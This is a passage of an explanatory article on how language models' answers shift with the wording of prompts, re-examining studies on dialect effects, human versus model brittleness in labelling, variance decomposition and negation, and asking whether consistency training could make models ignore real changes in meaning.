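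Sensitivity to wording becomes a question of fairness when the wording is typical of a particular group. Kunievsky and Evans point out that phrasing often goes with dialect or education, so a model whose answers depend on phrasing can repeatedly put the same people at a disadvantage. Such an effect could be predictable and similar across models, so that no other test would class it as capricious, and still serve no legitimate purpose. The shifts caused by "please" mostly cancel out over many questions, but a penalty for dialect would persist for someone who always writes in that dialect.

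An average measure of phrasing can miss this. Suppose that 5% of users write in a dialect and that the model's answers to them are half a standard deviation too low. This adds

0.05 × 0.95 × 0.5² ≈ 0.012

or 1.2% of the variance, much less than the 5–8% in the results above. GPT-4o-mini's back-translations probably also come out in fairly standard English, in which case a dialect penalty wouldn't appear in those results at all. To find one, researchers need to compare matched prompts in the two dialects directly.

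### How people react to the same edits

Whether a model is unusually sensitive depends partly on how people would react to the same change. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and five open models the same labelling tasks with the same altered instructions. The two tasks were rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it. For each text and each version of the instructions, they collected ten human labels and 100 from each model.

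They measured how far an edit moved the distribution of labels with a distance based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and rises as they diverge. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the models, which seems to make people the more sensitive of the two. However, small samples differ by chance. For two groups of n people choosing among k equally popular labels, the expected distance is roughly

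√((k − 1) / (4n))

If the scores are square roots of the divergence, which is what common software returns, this is 0.32 with ten people and five labels, the same as the human average. With 100 replies it is 0.10. Li, Papay and Klinger acknowledge that the two averages aren't directly comparable.

Their significance tests for the human labels are more useful, because they combine the evidence from all the texts. The table gives the distance averaged over the five models, and whether the test detected a shift in people:

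| Edit to the instructions | Offensiveness: models | Offensiveness: people | Emotion: models | Emotion: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different set of labels | 0.33 and 0.47 (two versions) | Yes | 0.42 | Yes |
| Request for a confidence score | 0.35 | Yes | 0.16 | No |
| Labels in a different order | 0.27 | Yes | 0.21 | No |
| Typing errors in the labels | 0.23 | No | 0.25 | Yes |
| Labels in capitals | 0.25 | No | 0.15 | No |
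| Request to be careful | 0.09 | No | 0.07 | Yes |
| Different conjunction | 0.06 | No | 0.03 | No |

Changing the set of labels affected the answers of both people and models, and it should, because it changes the request. For example, adding a rating between two old ones gives the respondent a new option. Capital letters are the clearest example of an edit that affected only the models' answers. A different conjunction had little effect on either group, and a request to be careful changed people's answers on one task but barely affected the models'.

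According to the abstract, typing errors and reversed labels affect people less than they affect models. The table only partly supports this, since each kind of edit had a detectable effect on people in one of the two tasks. Of the 18 tests, including three not listed here, eight were positive, when about one would be expected by chance.

Li, Papay and Klinger also report that the effect varied much more from edit to edit in the models (a standard deviation of 0.14) than in people (0.03). Some of the difference arises because they chose most of the edits for the human study by the size of the shifts these had caused in the models, picking especially large, middling and small ones. This guarantees a wide range for the models but not for people.

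They know of one earlier comparison, by Tjuatja and colleagues (2024), which used survey questions. They summarize it as finding that commercial models responded to wording changes that barely affected people's answers. Both studies therefore suggest that models react to some edits that people mostly ignore, though the five models in the newer study date from 2024 or earlier.

Human behaviour is the right standard when the model is standing in for human annotators or survey respondents, so its answers should shift when theirs do. It's a poor standard for factual questions, because people may choose a different label when the list is reversed, and a model that does the same reproduces their error.

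### The same answer to a different question

Kunievsky and Evans's decomposition can also show when a model misses a change in meaning. For example, they asked models how many ten-foot trucks to rent for 150, 500 or 1,000 moving boxes. The number of boxes explained 80.5% of the variance in the 70-billion-parameter Llama's answers, but only 2.4% of the variance in the 8-billion-parameter Llama's. They conclude that the smaller model hardly responds to the number of boxes.

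The shares hide how different the totals are. The smaller model's answers had a variance of about 3,410, which is a standard deviation of 58 trucks, and the larger model's had a variance of 2.43, or 1.6 trucks. The part that comes from the number of boxes is then

- for the smaller model: √(0.024 × 3,410) ≈ 9 trucks
- for the larger model: √(0.805 × 2.43) ≈ 1.4 trucks

The smaller model's average answer moved further when the number of boxes changed, but its typical answer may have hardly moved, because a few enormous estimates can shift an average. Either way, a single reply from this model is nearly useless to someone renting trucks. However, the results are as consistent with erratic answers as with answers that don't depend on the question.

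Another question asks how much weight an 80-kilo person would gain or lose in a month on 600, 2,000 or 3,500 calories a day. The calorie limit should change the answer, but it explained 1% of the variance or less in four of the five models. However, some of the recorded numbers can't be weights, because the variance for Gemma 12B implies a standard deviation of about 5,500 kilos. GPT-4o-mini could have produced a standard deviation that large by recording a figure such as 50,000 calories instead of the kilos in just one reply out of 80.

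A measure based on order would avoid this problem. It would compare replies for 150 boxes with replies for 1,000 in pairs and count how often the reply for 1,000 recommends more trucks, with ties counted as half. If that happens in about half of the pairs, the number of boxes isn't affecting the recommendation. A single absurd estimate can't change this result much.

The evidence on negation doesn't have this weakness, because each answer is either right or wrong. When a question was negated, the models Yoon and colleagues tested often repeated their original answer, especially if they had been confident of it. A large margin in favour of "Madrid" keeps a stray full stop from changing the answer, and it seems to keep "not" from changing it too.

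### Could training for consistency make this worse?

An obvious way to reduce prompt sensitivity is to train a model to give the same answer to every paraphrase of a question. The training also has to reward the model for changing its answer when the request changes, because a model that never changed its answer would meet the first goal perfectly.

The delivery example shows how a partial failure of this kind could go unnoticed. Suppose that training halves every difference between the model's average answers to similar prompts, whatever caused it:

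| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average answers for 10 and 20 stops | 100 and 200 minutes | 125 and 175 minutes |
| Gap between phrasings | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Variance due to purpose | 2,500 | 625 |
| Variance due to phrasing | 100 | 25 |
| Purpose as a share of these two | 96% | 96% |

The model is now twice as consistent across phrasings, but it underestimates the effect of ten extra stops by half. Kunievsky and Evans summarize how meaningful a model's variation is with the ratio in the last row, which doesn't change here. The loss would show up in the full decomposition, where the share due to purpose falls from 83% to 60% because the variance between repeated runs is still 400.

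Real training could have this effect in two ways. The training pairs may include paraphrases that don't quite preserve the meaning, which would teach the model to ignore a real difference. Or training may widen the margin of the usual answer without teaching the model which edits should change it. The negation results suggest that more questions with "not" would then get the old answer. Neither is inevitable, because a model could instead learn to represent meaning more accurately, which would reduce both kinds of failure.

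The decomposition and the labelling study compare finished models, so they can't show which of these outcomes is more common. An experiment could settle this by training one copy of a model on paraphrases alone and another on the same paraphrases plus pairs of near-identical questions with different answers, such as "Which city is the capital of Spain?" and "Which city is not the capital of Spain?" The experimenters would then test the original model and both copies on new examples of each kind. If the first copy gives both questions in such a pair the same answer more often than the original model does, and the second copy doesn't, then training on paraphrases alone causes the error and adding the pairs prevents it.
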